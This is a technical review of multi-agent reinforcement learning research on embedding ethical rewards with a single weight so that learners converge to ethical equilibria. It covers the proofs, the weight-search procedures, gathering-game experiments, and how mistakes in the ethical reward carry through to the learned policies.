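Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues aim for a dominant equilibrium because an agent can look for a dominant policy without predicting what the others will do. In their experiments, each agent runs its own Q-learning and treats the others as part of the environment. The convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't cover this arrangement, because it assumes a fixed environment and the other agents change as they learn. But a dominant policy remains the right one to learn even as they change. Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) that independent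 learners have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, but are more likely to if a dominant one exists.

### Ethical rewards for every agent

In a multi-objective Markov game, each agent receives a list of rewards at every step. In the ethical version, this list contains the agent's individual reward R0 and its ethical reward Re = RN + RE. RN and RE depend on the state and the agent's own action, but not on the other agents' actions in that step.

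The ethical reward must also satisfy an equal-treatment condition, under which every agent receives the same normative and evaluative rewards for the same actions. This has to mean the same actions in the same circumstances, because in the gathering game described below, an agent receives a penalty for taking a donated apple if it has plenty, but not if it is hungry.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then adapt the earlier definitions to several agents:

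- A policy is ethical with respect to the others' policies if it earns the highest normative return and the highest evaluative return that the agent could earn against them.
- It is best-ethical if it also has the highest individual return among those ethical policies. In a best-ethical equilibrium, every agent's policy is best-ethical with respect to the rest.
- It is best-ethically-dominant if it is best-ethical whatever the others do. If every agent follows such a policy, the joint policy is a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium.

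The last definition is much more demanding than the second. A best-ethical equilibrium only requires each agent to respond well to the others' actual policies, while a best-ethically-dominant policy must be the right response whatever the other agents do, even if they steal, stand still or walk in circles.

### The existence theorem

The main theorem is that if a game has a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, some ethical weight w makes that equilibrium dominant in the game with the single reward R0 + w·Re. The weight is the same for every agent because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues think it would be unfair to give some agents more incentive than others, although they note that separate weights would also work.

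We can prove this with the ratios from the single-agent case. Let π be an agent's best-ethically-dominant policy, ρ any other policy for that agent, and σ the policies of everybody else. If ρ has a lower ethical return than π against σ, then π has the higher weighted sum when

w > [V0(ρ, σ) − V0(π, σ)] / [Ve(π, σ) − Ve(ρ, σ)]

As before, ties in ethical return are not a problem and a finite game has a largest ratio, so any weight above that ratio makes π a best response to every deterministic σ. The published proof also covers only deterministic policies.

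That proof is less direct and leaves out a step. It shows that with a large enough weight, no policy can be dominant unless it is best-ethically-dominant, which would also be true if no policy were dominant at all. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez include the missing step in an earlier workshop version, *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*. They show that once the weight is large enough, a best-ethically-dominant policy is a best response to whatever the other agents do.

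The workshop version also aims for a stronger result, that every Nash equilibrium of the weighted game is ethical. This is useful because independent learners that converge could converge to any equilibrium. Suppose that the weight is above the largest ratio and that some agent in an equilibrium earns less ethical return than it could. Switching to π would then increase its weighted return, which contradicts the assumption that the joint policy is an equilibrium. Every agent in an equilibrium must therefore have the highest ethical return available against the others' policies and, by the same reasoning, the highest individual return compatible with it.

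### Computing one weight for everybody

The largest ratio now ranges over the policies of all the other agents too, which makes a direct search even less practical than before. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues split the game into single-agent problems and solve each of them twice:

1. Choose any joint policy, for example one in which everybody stands still.
2. For each agent, fix the others' policies and solve the resulting MDP with ethics ranked first and the agent's own task second.
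3. Join the solutions into one joint policy, which is the target.
4. For each agent, fix the others at their target policies and compute the smallest ethical weight with the single-agent algorithm.
5. Use the largest of these weights for everybody.

The arbitrary choice in the first step does not affect the result if each agent has a single best-ethical policy that is the same whatever the other agents do. Solving the problem against agents that stand still then gives the same answer as solving it against agents that behave in any other way.

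The workshop paper applies the procedure to a civility game in which both agents learn and the garbage can appear in front of either. The agent on the right has the returns from the first table of this reference and needs a weight above 0.7. The agent on the left has one more cell to cross, so its returns are (−0.59, 2.4) for using the bin and (0.59, 0) for only avoiding harm. Its threshold is 1.18/2.4, or about 0.49, which is 0.7 times the other agent's threshold because the delay affects its arrival one step later and the discount factor is 0.7. The procedure adds 0.01 to the larger threshold, and with the resulting weight of 0.71 both agents learned to take the garbage to the bin.

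The number of single-agent problems grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but the states in each problem include the positions of all the agents. On a grid with 12 cells, two agents can be in 144 combinations of positions, and ten agents can be in about 62 billion. The number of states therefore still limits the procedure.

### The extra condition

Steps 4 and 5 test each agent only against others who already behave ethically, so they find a weight at which the target is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem states that there is a weight at which the target is dominant, which is a stronger claim. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore introduce Condition 1, which requires the target to be a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game exactly when it is a dominant one. Every dominant equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so the condition adds only that the target is dominant whenever it is a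 Nash equilibrium.

Their second theorem is that, under Condition 1, a weight that makes the target a Nash equilibrium also makes it dominant. This restates the condition, so the proof only needs to cite it. Whether the procedure works in an environment therefore depends entirely on showing that the condition holds there. The researchers hoped to develop a test for whether a game has the required equilibria, but noted that testing for dominant equilibria in Markov games was still an open problem.

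The informal justification is that in some situations only a few agents need to act. In an example from the philosopher Peter Singer, a child who cannot swim falls into a shallow pond that several agents are crossing, and only one of them needs to go in. An agent should be hardest to motivate when the others are already behaving well, so a weight that is sufficient in that case should always be sufficient.

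But the pond environment may not have a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, which is a more basic requirement. Suppose that one agent is one step from the child, another is three steps away, and whoever pulls the child out earns the bonus. The farther agent's best-ethical policy is to keep walking if the nearer one goes in, since it then has no bonus to earn, and to turn back if the nearer one ignores the child. No single policy is best-ethical in both cases, so even the existence theorem doesn't apply. It would apply if both agents stood beside the child and each earned a bonus for going in, in which case both would go in.

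### When a good act pays only if others join

Adding an ethical reward to games with one decision shows which social problems fail Condition 1. Suppose cooperating is the ethical act and earns an ethical reward of 1 whatever the other player does. Cooperating is then best-ethically-dominant, so the existence theorem applies.

Let R be the payoff when both players cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) classifies games by T − R and P − S, which it calls greed and fear after the two reasons for defecting. These differences are also thresholds for the ethical weight w. A player cooperates with a cooperator if w exceeds T − R, and with a defector if w exceeds P − S. The procedure calculates only T − R, because it assumes that the other player already cooperates.

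The payoffs below are those that Leibo and colleagues give for three standard games.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Condition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | holds |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | holds |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | fails |

The condition holds if greed is at least as large as fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma only just satisfies it, because the two are equal. If S were −1, the procedure would still return a threshold of 1, although dominance would require a weight above 2.

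In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even without an ethical reward, so the procedure would accept any positive weight. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium unless the weight is above 1. With a weight of 0.1, for example, a player who cooperates alone gets 0.1 instead of the 1 they would get by defecting.

Learners could easily end up in the bad equilibrium. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) describe players who start with a belief about how likely the other is to cooperate, act on it and update it after each round. With the payoffs above, a player cooperates if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is at least (1 − w)/2, which is 50% without an ethical reward and 45% with a weight of 0.1. Two players who both start below this threshold will defect, see each other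 defect and become more pessimistic. With a weight above 1, they cooperate whatever they believe.

The problem can be worse with more agents. In one of Peysakhovich and Lerer's games, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives a multiple of the lowest effort, minus their own effort. Suppose the multiple is 2 and each unit of effort earns an ethical reward of 1. If everybody else chooses 5, a player will choose 5 even without the ethical reward, so the procedure again accepts any positive weight. But if a single player chooses 0, the others lose 1 for each unit of effort, and they will keep working only if the weight is above 1.

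Peysakhovich and Lerer instead try including partners' rewards in an agent's own reward. In the two-player Stag Hunt, doing this for one agent helped almost as much as doing it for both. In the five-player game, doing it even for many of the agents sometimes made no difference.

For games of this kind, the designer can compute the threshold for every action the others might take and use the largest. A larger Markov game has too many policies to check, so a designer who suspects that a good act depends on others joining in should use a weight well above the one the procedure returns.

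A designer might instead give the bonus only when the joint effort succeeds, for example when two agents together lift a beam off a trapped pedestrian. This is worse, because the game no longer has a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. An agent should lift if its partner will help, but if the partner never helps, the agent can't earn the bonus and its best-ethical policy is to walk on.

### The ethical gathering game

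Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test their procedure on a variation of Leibo and colleagues' Gathering game. In the original, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce. The ethical version replaces the beam with a donation box, and its moral value is beneficence, or helping others.

Two agents move on a grid of four by three cells, three of which grow apples. At each step, an empty apple cell has a 5% chance of growing a new apple if no agent is on it. Each agent needs ten apples to survive. If both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. Agents can also put an apple in a box or take one out. The box holds 1, 5 or 15 apples, depending on the version.

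The rewards for each agent are:

| Reward | When the agent receives it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | at each step with fewer than ten apples | −1 |
| Individual | picks up an apple from the ground | +1 |
| Individual | donates an apple | −1 |
| Normative | tries to take a donated apple when it has ten or more | −1 |
| Evaluative | donates when it has more than ten and the box isn't full | +0.7 |

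Counting every apple would give more than five million states in the versions the researchers consider. They reduce this to 18,432 by recording only whether an agent has no apples, too few, exactly enough or more than enough, and whether the box is empty, holds one apple, holds several or is full. An agent observes its own supply but not the other's, so it can't detect whether the other is starving. The abstraction also omits some of what determines the next state, since an agent with "too few" apples might need one more or nine more. The process it observes is therefore no longer strictly an MDP, which is another reason the convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't apply.

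For the box with five places, the less efficient agent needs a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one 1.6, so the procedure sets the weight to 2.6. The weight is 2.2 for a box with one place and 1.9 for a box with 15. It rises and then falls as the box gets larger, and the researchers don't explain why. The calculation took about an hour for each version, and training took 24 hours.

### What a donation is worth

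Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give a payoff table for one situation, in which both agents have apples to spare, the box is neither full nor empty, and no apples are nearby. Donating gives an agent an immediate reward of 0.7w − 1, taking an apple gives −w, and any other action gives 0. The other agent's choice doesn't affect these rewards. Donating therefore gives a positive immediate reward only if w is above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. All three computed weights are higher than this.

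If there is an apple within reach, the threshold is higher. Suppose that an agent has one apple to spare, another apple is one step away, the box has plenty of room and the other agent is far off. The agent can donate first, pick up the new apple and donate that too, or it can pick up the new apple first and then donate twice. Both orders take three steps and end in the same state. With d = 0.7w − 1 for each donation and a discount factor of 0.8, the returns are:

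Donate first: d + 0.8 + 0.64d

Pick up first: 1 + 0.8d + 0.64d

The difference is 0.2(d − 1), so donating first is better only if d exceeds 1, which requires a weight above 2/0.7, or about 2.86. The best-ethical policy donates any surplus immediately, but at the computed weights an agent does better by picking up the apple first. The abstract states may explain the discrepancy, or the calculation may have considered only the start of the game. The first donations happen around step 100, and at a discount factor of 0.8, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its size. The one-step delay is harmless here, but it means the computed weights don't produce exactly the intended policy.

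### Whether the game meets the conditions

The researchers argue informally that the game satisfies the existence theorem and Condition 1. They say that, whatever the other agent does, an agent does best to gather apples and, once it has enough, to donate any surplus and take none from the box.

The first of two problems with this is that an agent with ten apples can repeatedly take one from the box, put it back and earn the bonus of 0.7. The policy with the highest evaluative return does this, and it violates the norm each time. As with the bin on the lawn, no policy has both the highest normative return and the highest evaluative return, so the game has no ethical policy by the paper's definition.

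Defining an ethical policy as one that maximises the sum Re easily fixes this problem. Taking an apple and returning it then earns −1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44, so it isn't worthwhile. However, the fix fails with any bonus above 1.25, because the cycle then has a positive ethical return. The paper nevertheless states that another positive bonus, such as 2.34, would lead to the same equilibria.

The second problem is that agents compete for apples. Suppose both agents stand on the same cell, with two apples one step away in different directions. The less efficient agent would lose a contest for the same apple, so it does better to go for the one the efficient agent leaves. Its best move therefore depends on where the efficient agent goes, and no single policy is best against every policy the efficient agent might follow. This affects both the individual and the ethical return, because an agent with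 ten apples can donate sooner if it finds another apple sooner. The problem doesn't appear in the payoff table because the table describes a state without apples nearby.

The game therefore has no best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, and neither theorem strictly covers it. The decision about what to do with a surplus apple, which the ethical reward is meant to influence, may be close to dominant. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues later conceded that larger and more realistic environments hardly ever have a policy that is optimal whatever the other agents do. In their 2025 paper, they require only a Nash equilibrium and assume that a sufficient weight exists.

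### Results

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained the agents for 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps, with each agent running its own Q-learning. They then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each version, with about 40 apples growing on average in each simulation. For comparison, they also trained agents with only the individual reward.

| Version | Weight | Less efficient agent's apples | More efficient agent's apples | Apples left in the box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
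|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Box of 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box of 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box of 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

Without the ethical reward, the less efficient agent starved in 60% of the simulations. With it, the more efficient agent collected enough apples for itself and then began donating to the box. The less efficient agent took apples from the box until it had enough, and later donated as well. Even when the box could hold only one apple, both agents survived in all 50 simulations. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but it does not guarantee survival, since the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

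The Gini ratio measures inequality. For two agents, the version used here is the difference between their apple counts divided by the total, so it is 0 if they have the same number and 1 if one has everything. It falls as the box gets larger. Once both agents can survive, this is mostly because both end up with fewer apples. With the largest box, the less efficient agent has three fewer than with the smallest, and the more efficient agent has 13 fewer. The missing apples are in the box, where neither agent needs them any longer, because the agents receive the ethical reward for each donation until the box is full, whether or not anyone is hungry.

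### Learners that rank the rewards themselves

In the environment with the five-place box, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also gave the two rewards separately to agents that use a lexicographic version of Q-learning. When the agents ranked ethics first, both survived and filled the box, but the more efficient agent ended up with about five fewer apples than in the weighted environment. When they ranked their own task first, only the more efficient agent survived.

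The researchers attribute the five missing apples to the use of a single-agent algorithm, which isn't guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium among several learners. But their own agents also use a single-agent algorithm and have no such guarantee in this game. The difference could equally come from how well each algorithm learns, and one comparison in one environment can't separate the two explanations.

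The result with the task ranked first supports the group's earlier worry that agents might disregard a separate ethical reward. However, the experiment suggests that in a team whose agents all belong to one designer, ranking ethics first also keeps every agent alive, and the designer doesn't need to compute a weight.

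## Approximating the weight in large environments

The exact method keeps a set of return vectors for every state, so it works only in small environments. It also assumes every agent can see the whole state, and its guarantee holds only for learners that converge to an optimal policy, which rules out deep reinforcement learning.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give up the proof in their approximate embedding and use neural networks throughout. They test it on a gathering game with more than 10^64 states, far too many for a table with one entry per state. The agents may see only part of the state. In a 2024 version of the game, each agent saw only the nine-by-nine square of cells around it.

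The method has three steps:

1. Train the agents to put ethics first and their own task second. The result is the target joint policy.
2. Search for the lowest weight w at which agents trained on R0 + w·Re earn about as much ethical return as the target.
3. Build the environment with that single reward.

### Learning the target policy

The first step builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used deep learning algorithm. One neural network, the policy, gives the probability of each action. Another, the critic, estimates the agent's expected return. After each batch of experience, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic estimated, while limiting how much the policy can change at once.

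*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adapted PPO to ranked objectives for a single agent. With ethics ranked first, the algorithm raises the ethical return. It also raises the individual return, but more slowly and on the condition that the ethical return stays within a small tolerance of the level it has reached. A number called a Lagrange multiplier enforces this condition. It grows while the ethical return is too low and shrinks, but never below zero, while the ethical return is high enough. Each update still follows a weighted sum of the two objectives, but the algorithm adjusts the weights as it learns.

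Mayoral-Macau and colleagues extended this algorithm to several agents and called the result MALPPO. During training, the critic receives every agent's observations, but each agent chooses its actions using only its own.

The convergence proof for the original algorithm doesn't apply to MALPPO, because it covers one agent with two-layer networks. Even there, the error it allows vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide. The original algorithm can also fail at its first objective without failing at its second. In one experiment in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a car had to cross a busy intersection, with avoiding collisions ranked above arriving. The car collided about as often as a randomly driven one, but it still got better at arriving. If MALPPO failed like this, the target would have a low ethical return, and the second step would be a search for a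 weight that reproduces that low return.

### Searching for the weight

To test a weight, the Ethical Weight Finder trains the agents on the weighted reward and compares their ethical returns with the target's. The weight passes if

|sum over all agents of (Ve after training − Ve of the target)| < τ

where τ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. The search then works by bisection:

1. Start with an interval from 0, which gives no ethical reward, to an upper limit that the designer expects to be large enough.
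2. Test the weight in the middle of the interval.
3. If it passes, make it the new upper end. If it fails, make it the new lower end.
4. Repeat until the interval is no wider than a chosen precision ε, then return the upper end.

*Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues), a workshop version of the same work, gives the full procedure. The search never tests the original upper limit but returns it if every trial fails, so a designer should test that limit separately.

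The experiments used an upper limit of 10, a precision of 0.2 and a tolerance of 4. There were two settings, one in which a minority of the agents gather apples efficiently and one in which a majority do. The final intervals determine the whole sequence of trials:

| Trial | Minority setting | Majority setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 passes | 5 passes |
| 2 | 2.5 passes | 2.5 passes |
| 3 | 1.25 fails | 1.25 fails |
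| 4 | 1.875 fails | 1.875 passes |
| 5 | 2.1875 fails | 1.5625 fails |
| 6 | 2.34375 fails | 1.71875 passes |
| Result | 2.5 | 1.71875 |

The third trial had little chance of success, because a donation breaks even only at a weight of about 1.43, as in the small game. Starting the interval there would have avoided this trial. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of a particular environment could speed up the search, but they wanted a general method.

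Wasted trials matter because each one requires training all the agents from scratch. A trial took 70 million steps on average, or 140,000 games of 500 steps, and learning the target took another 80 million. Six trials plus the target therefore took about 500 million steps for each setting. The paper gives a total of 420 million, which matches the six trials alone. Halving the final interval would require one more trial.

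Mayoral Macau and colleagues used a different search in their 2024 version. They trained the agents with a weight of 10, assuming that was enough, and used the result as the target. They then trained the agents with a weight of 0 and calculated the weight at which the two weighted sums are equal for each agent. One efficient agent had returns of (−164.65, 15.33) under the target and (−125.33, −0.28) without an ethical reward, so its sums are equal at a weight of 39.32/15.61, or about 2.5. They rounded this up to 2.6, trained the agents again and found that they matched the target.

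The old search took only three training runs, compared with seven for the newer method. But it raises the weight by a small fixed amount each time, so with steps of 0.1 it could need about 100 runs in the worst case. The crossing point is also only a heuristic, because it compares a game where every agent follows the target with one where none does, whereas an equilibrium depends on what one agent could gain by changing its policy alone.

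### Results in the large gathering game

Each setting has five agents and a donation box for 15 apples, and an agent needs 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple, and inefficient agents succeed in 15%. The minority setting has two efficient agents, and the majority setting has four.

After finding the weights, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained new agents in the resulting environments. These agents used independent PPO, in which each agent has its own networks and nothing coordinates the training. The table shows how often all five agents survived:

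| Setting | Weight | No ethical reward | Target policy | New agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority efficient | 2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority efficient | 1.71875 | 66% | 99% | 98% |

The improvement is large, especially in the minority setting. The researchers say that inefficient agents cannot survive without help in either setting. But in the majority setting, everybody survived in two thirds of the games even when donating brought no reward, so help seems to have been useful there but not always necessary.

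Unlike the study of the small game, this one reports no Gini ratio. It does report each agent's returns, averaged over 2,000 games, from which we can calculate averages for the two groups:

| Agents | Ve, target | Ve, new agents | V0, target | V0, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority setting, efficient | 17.6 | 17.9 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| Minority setting, inefficient | 1.7 | 0.6 | −7.8 | −9.8 |
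| Majority setting, efficient | 7.1 | 7.3 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| Majority setting, inefficient | 0.8 | 0.0 | −7.9 | −18.1 |

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write that the new agents achieve better individual returns than the target, but this is true only of the efficient agents, on average. The inefficient agents did worse in both settings. The five agents' total individual return fell from 29.1 to 24.0 in the minority setting and from 67.2 to 60.4 in the majority setting. The researchers explain that the efficient agents learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for the others.

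The weight test could not have detected this, because it ignores individual returns. It also sums all the agents' ethical returns, so one agent's gain can offset another's loss. In the majority setting, the new agents' total ethical return was within 0.2 of the target's, although the inefficient agent had almost entirely stopped donating and was much worse off. A designer who cares about the weakest agent should compare both returns for each agent.

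### What happens when the weight is too large

During the search, weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual returns and raised their ethical returns only slightly. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues take this as evidence that a designer should look for the smallest sufficient weight. In their 2024 paper, they give a reason to expect such harm: large rewards can destabilise neural network training.

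However, the slight rise in ethical return suggests another explanation. In the exact theory for one agent, every weight above the threshold gives the same ethical return. If a weight of 5 really gives a higher ethical return than a weight of 2.5, then 2.5 may be below the exact threshold and have passed only because of the tolerance. A tolerance of 4 is about 10% of the target's total ethical return in the minority setting and 14% in the majority setting. On this explanation, agents with a weight of 5 give up some individual return to make the last few donations, which an agent that puts ethics first ought to accept.

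The 2024 experiments give some support to the technical explanation. On a map of 16 by 32 cells with five agents, the two efficient agents earned 13 and 27 less on their own task with a weight of 10 than with a weight of 2.6, and their ethical return was no higher. But on a map half that size with three agents, the efficient agent did slightly better on both objectives with a weight of 10 than with a weight of 2.8.

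### What the method assumes

The target is supposed to be a Nash equilibrium in which every agent puts ethics first. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, concede that deep learning may reach only an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. (This ε is unrelated to the precision of the search.) They do not estimate ε. One could get a lower bound on it by fixing four agents' policies, training the fifth against them and measuring its gain. This would take one more training run per agent.

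Bisection also assumes that every weight below some threshold fails and every weight above it passes. For a single agent that finds the exact optimum, a short argument shows that a larger weight never lowers the ethical return. Suppose policy A is optimal at a weight of 1 and policy B at a weight of 2. Then

V0(A) + Ve(A) ≥ V0(B) + Ve(B)

V0(B) + 2·Ve(B) ≥ V0(A) + 2·Ve(A)

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves Ve(B) ≥ Ve(A). The same works for any two weights.

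With several agents, this argument fails because the same weight can lead to several equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, agents could settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection at a weight of 0.625. If they cooperated in the trial, the weight would pass and the search would move on to lower weights. Other agents could then defect in the finished environment. The method's definition of an ethical environment allows this because it requires only that at least one equilibrium be ethical.

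Training with large rewards is unstable, which is a problem here too. If a weight far above the threshold failed the test because training broke down, the search would move to even larger weights, away from the answer. The search also trains only once at each weight and never repeats a test. If a sufficient weight fails by chance, the final weight will be larger than necessary, which is usually tolerable. It is worse if an insufficient weight passes by chance, because the final weight may then be too small. Repeating the training several times at the final weight would be a useful safeguard and would take little compute compared with the search.

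Mayoral-Macau and colleagues openly assume that a sufficient weight exists, and they say their algorithm doesn't compute the exact minimum weight. They use the existence of an ethical equilibrium to argue that weights divide into failing and passing ones, but they do not discuss multiple equilibria or unlucky runs.

Their stated aim is for any third party's agent to learn to act ethically, whatever its learning algorithm, but their evidence is limited to the algorithms they tried. They searched for the weight with a version of PPO that has a shared critic, and the weight still worked for agents that used independent PPO. This is a useful check, but the two algorithms are closely related. The workshop version concludes that the incentive works independently of the learning algorithm, but the later conference paper leaves that phrase out of its conclusion.

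The researchers offer the survival rates, the similar ethical returns and observations of the agents' behavior instead of a proof. In the 2024 experiments, agents trained with the final weights never took a donated apple they didn't need in 1,000 games. In the later experiments, efficient agents gave away their surplus, and agents took apples from the box only when they didn't have enough.

All of this evidence comes from versions of one game. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that no other multi-agent environments with ethical objectives exist yet, so new ones would have to be built. They plan to adapt a game about cleaning and to make the search more efficient. The 2026 article by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues returns to guaranteed results for a single agent. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* (Rosen, 2026) outlines a related approach for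 cooperating teams, which also turns a ranking into a single reward and ranks the team's task last among its moral priorities.

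## How mistakes in the ethical reward reach the guaranteed policy

Both the exact algorithm and the approximate search start from an existing ethical reward. The existence theorem says that, for any such reward, good or bad, a large enough weight makes the agent maximise it first and pursue its own task second. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent's optimal policy is ethical in the ordinary sense, provided that only ethical policies earn the highest ethical return.

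This condition is weaker than requiring a correctly specified reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how agents exploit flawed rewards, calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. The embedding can tolerate many such failures, because only the top of the order has to be right. For example, a reward that wrongly ranked throwing garbage at people above pushing it aside would do no harm if using the bin still ranked above both. This assumes, as before, that the agent finds the optimum.

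In their 2023 multi-agent paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in the Barcelona group assume that the ethical reward is "already provided to us" and contains all the ethical knowledge the environment requires. They describe the rewards in their gathering game as "an illustrative example". They acknowledge that the environment they produce is ethical "only if the appropriate ethical knowledge has been provided", and that the agents will maximise a wrong reward if a malicious designer supplies one. They recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application.

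The soundness theorem from 2022 shows that the reward correctly encodes a given list of norms and evaluations, but it doesn't remove the condition, because the list itself may be wrong. The states also limit what the reward can express, because neither step of the method changes them. If the states don't record whether the other pedestrian is a child, no ethical reward can depend on that.

### Mistakes of scale

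Some mistakes are harmless. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a designer can replace the two components of the ethical reward with

α·RN + c and β·RE + d

for any positive α and β and any constants c and d, and the procedure will still lead to the same target equilibrium, provided that Condition 1 holds in both versions. A policy that maximises VN also maximises α·VN plus a constant, and the same is true of VE, so the set of ethical policies stays the same. Only the weight changes. Halving the bonus for using the bin in the 2022 civility game, for example, doubles the threshold from 7 to 14, and the agent still learns to use the bin. The designer doesn't have to know whether using the bin deserves a reward of 1 or 0.5.

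*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, lists the choice of numerical scales as an unsolved problem, because an objective with large numbers can dominate the others by accident. The embedding algorithm has the advantage of finding the scale itself when one objective is supposed to dominate.

One limit of the theorem is that it is useful only if some policy is best on both components, which is not so in the example of the bin on the lawn. It also seems not to be so in an experiment by Dargasz, who applied the Barcelona algorithm to the robot that delivers packages across a bridge. The robot could set off at once to save a drowning person and push somebody off the bridge, or wait one step for the bridge to clear. It learned to wait. Dargasz explains that a push had a penalty of 1, while one step of delay reduced the reward for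 the rescue only slightly. If so, the sensible result depended on the relative size of two hand-picked numbers. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step reduces the rescue bonus by about 1%, so a penalty below 0.01 would have made pushing the better option.

The other limit is that the proof assumes a constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, which is true only if all episodes last equally long. In the civility game, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 to the ethical reward at every step. The ethical policy arrives on the sixth step and collects an extra 0.29 after discounting. A policy that uses the bin just as quickly but then wanders forever collects an extra 0.33. The two policies had the same ethical return before the change, but now the wandering policy has more, so with a large enough ethical weight the agent will never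 reach its goal. Smith and colleagues also list the choice of a zero point for each objective as an open question.

### Three mistakes in the civility game

The examples below use the three published policies of the 2022 civility game, plus a hypothetical fourth in which the agent stands still forever, and change only the ethical reward. An agent that stands still receives −1 at every step, so its individual return is −1/0.3, or −3.33. The other individual returns are 4.67 for the unethical policy, 1.43 for the regimented one and 0.59 for the ethical one. The middle columns of the table show each policy's ethical return.

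| Ethical reward | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical | Stands still | Target policy | w must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 | Ethical | 7 |
| Without the norm | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 | Ethical | 17 |
| Without the praise | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Regimented | 6.5 |
| With praise for standing still | −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.33 | Stands still | 42 |

If the designer forgets the norm against hitting people, the agent still learns to put the garbage in the bin, where it can't hit anybody. But the weight now has to be above 4.08/0.24 = 17, because the bonus alone must outweigh the 4.08 that the unethical policy gains on the task. The mistake doesn't show in the agent's behaviour in this street, but in a street without a bin, nothing would stop the agent from throwing the garbage at somebody. If the norm instead dropped out after the designer had computed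 the weight, for example because of a programming error, the weight would still be the original 7.1, and the unethical policy would score 4.67 while the ethical one scored 2.29.

If the designer forgets the praise for using the bin, the regimented and ethical policies tie at an ethical return of 0. The regimented policy has the higher individual return, so it becomes the target, and any weight above 3.24/0.5, or about 6.5, guarantees it. The agent hurts nobody but uses the bin only when this doesn't slow it down. Even then, it has no reason to prefer the bin to an equally convenient spot.

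The last mistake is to praise the wrong behaviour. A designer who wants the agent to give way to others might add a bonus of 0.1 for every step that it stands still. Standing still forever then earns 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, which is more than the 0.24 for using the bin, so the algorithm treats standing still as the ethical-optimal policy. To make an ethical gain of 0.093 outweigh an individual loss of 3.92, the weight has to rise to about 42.

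All three rewards pass the test for whether an ethical policy exists, because in each case the highest Ve equals the highest VE. The size of the weight isn't a reliable sign of wrong behaviour either, since the agent behaves correctly with a weight of 17 but wrongly with a weight of 6.5, which is close to the correct one.

### How strict priority magnifies small mistakes

Reducing the bonus for standing still to 0.01 per step does not fix the problem. Standing still from the beginning then earns only 0.033, far less than using the bin, but the agent can do both. It puts the garbage in the bin on the fifth step and then stands still forever, one step away from its goal. This earns 0.24 for the bin and 0.0056 for standing still, slightly more in total than the ethical policy earns. The agent's individual return is again −3.33, so the weight has to exceed 3.92/0.0056, or about 700. The algorithm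 will find such a weight, and the agent will never reach its goal.

Making the bonus smaller doesn't help. Arriving at the goal earns no ethical return, so an agent that uses the bin and arrives earns as much ethical return as one that uses the bin and stays away. Any error in the ethical reward, however small, can break this tie, and then the reward of 20 for arriving no longer affects which of the two behaviours is chosen.

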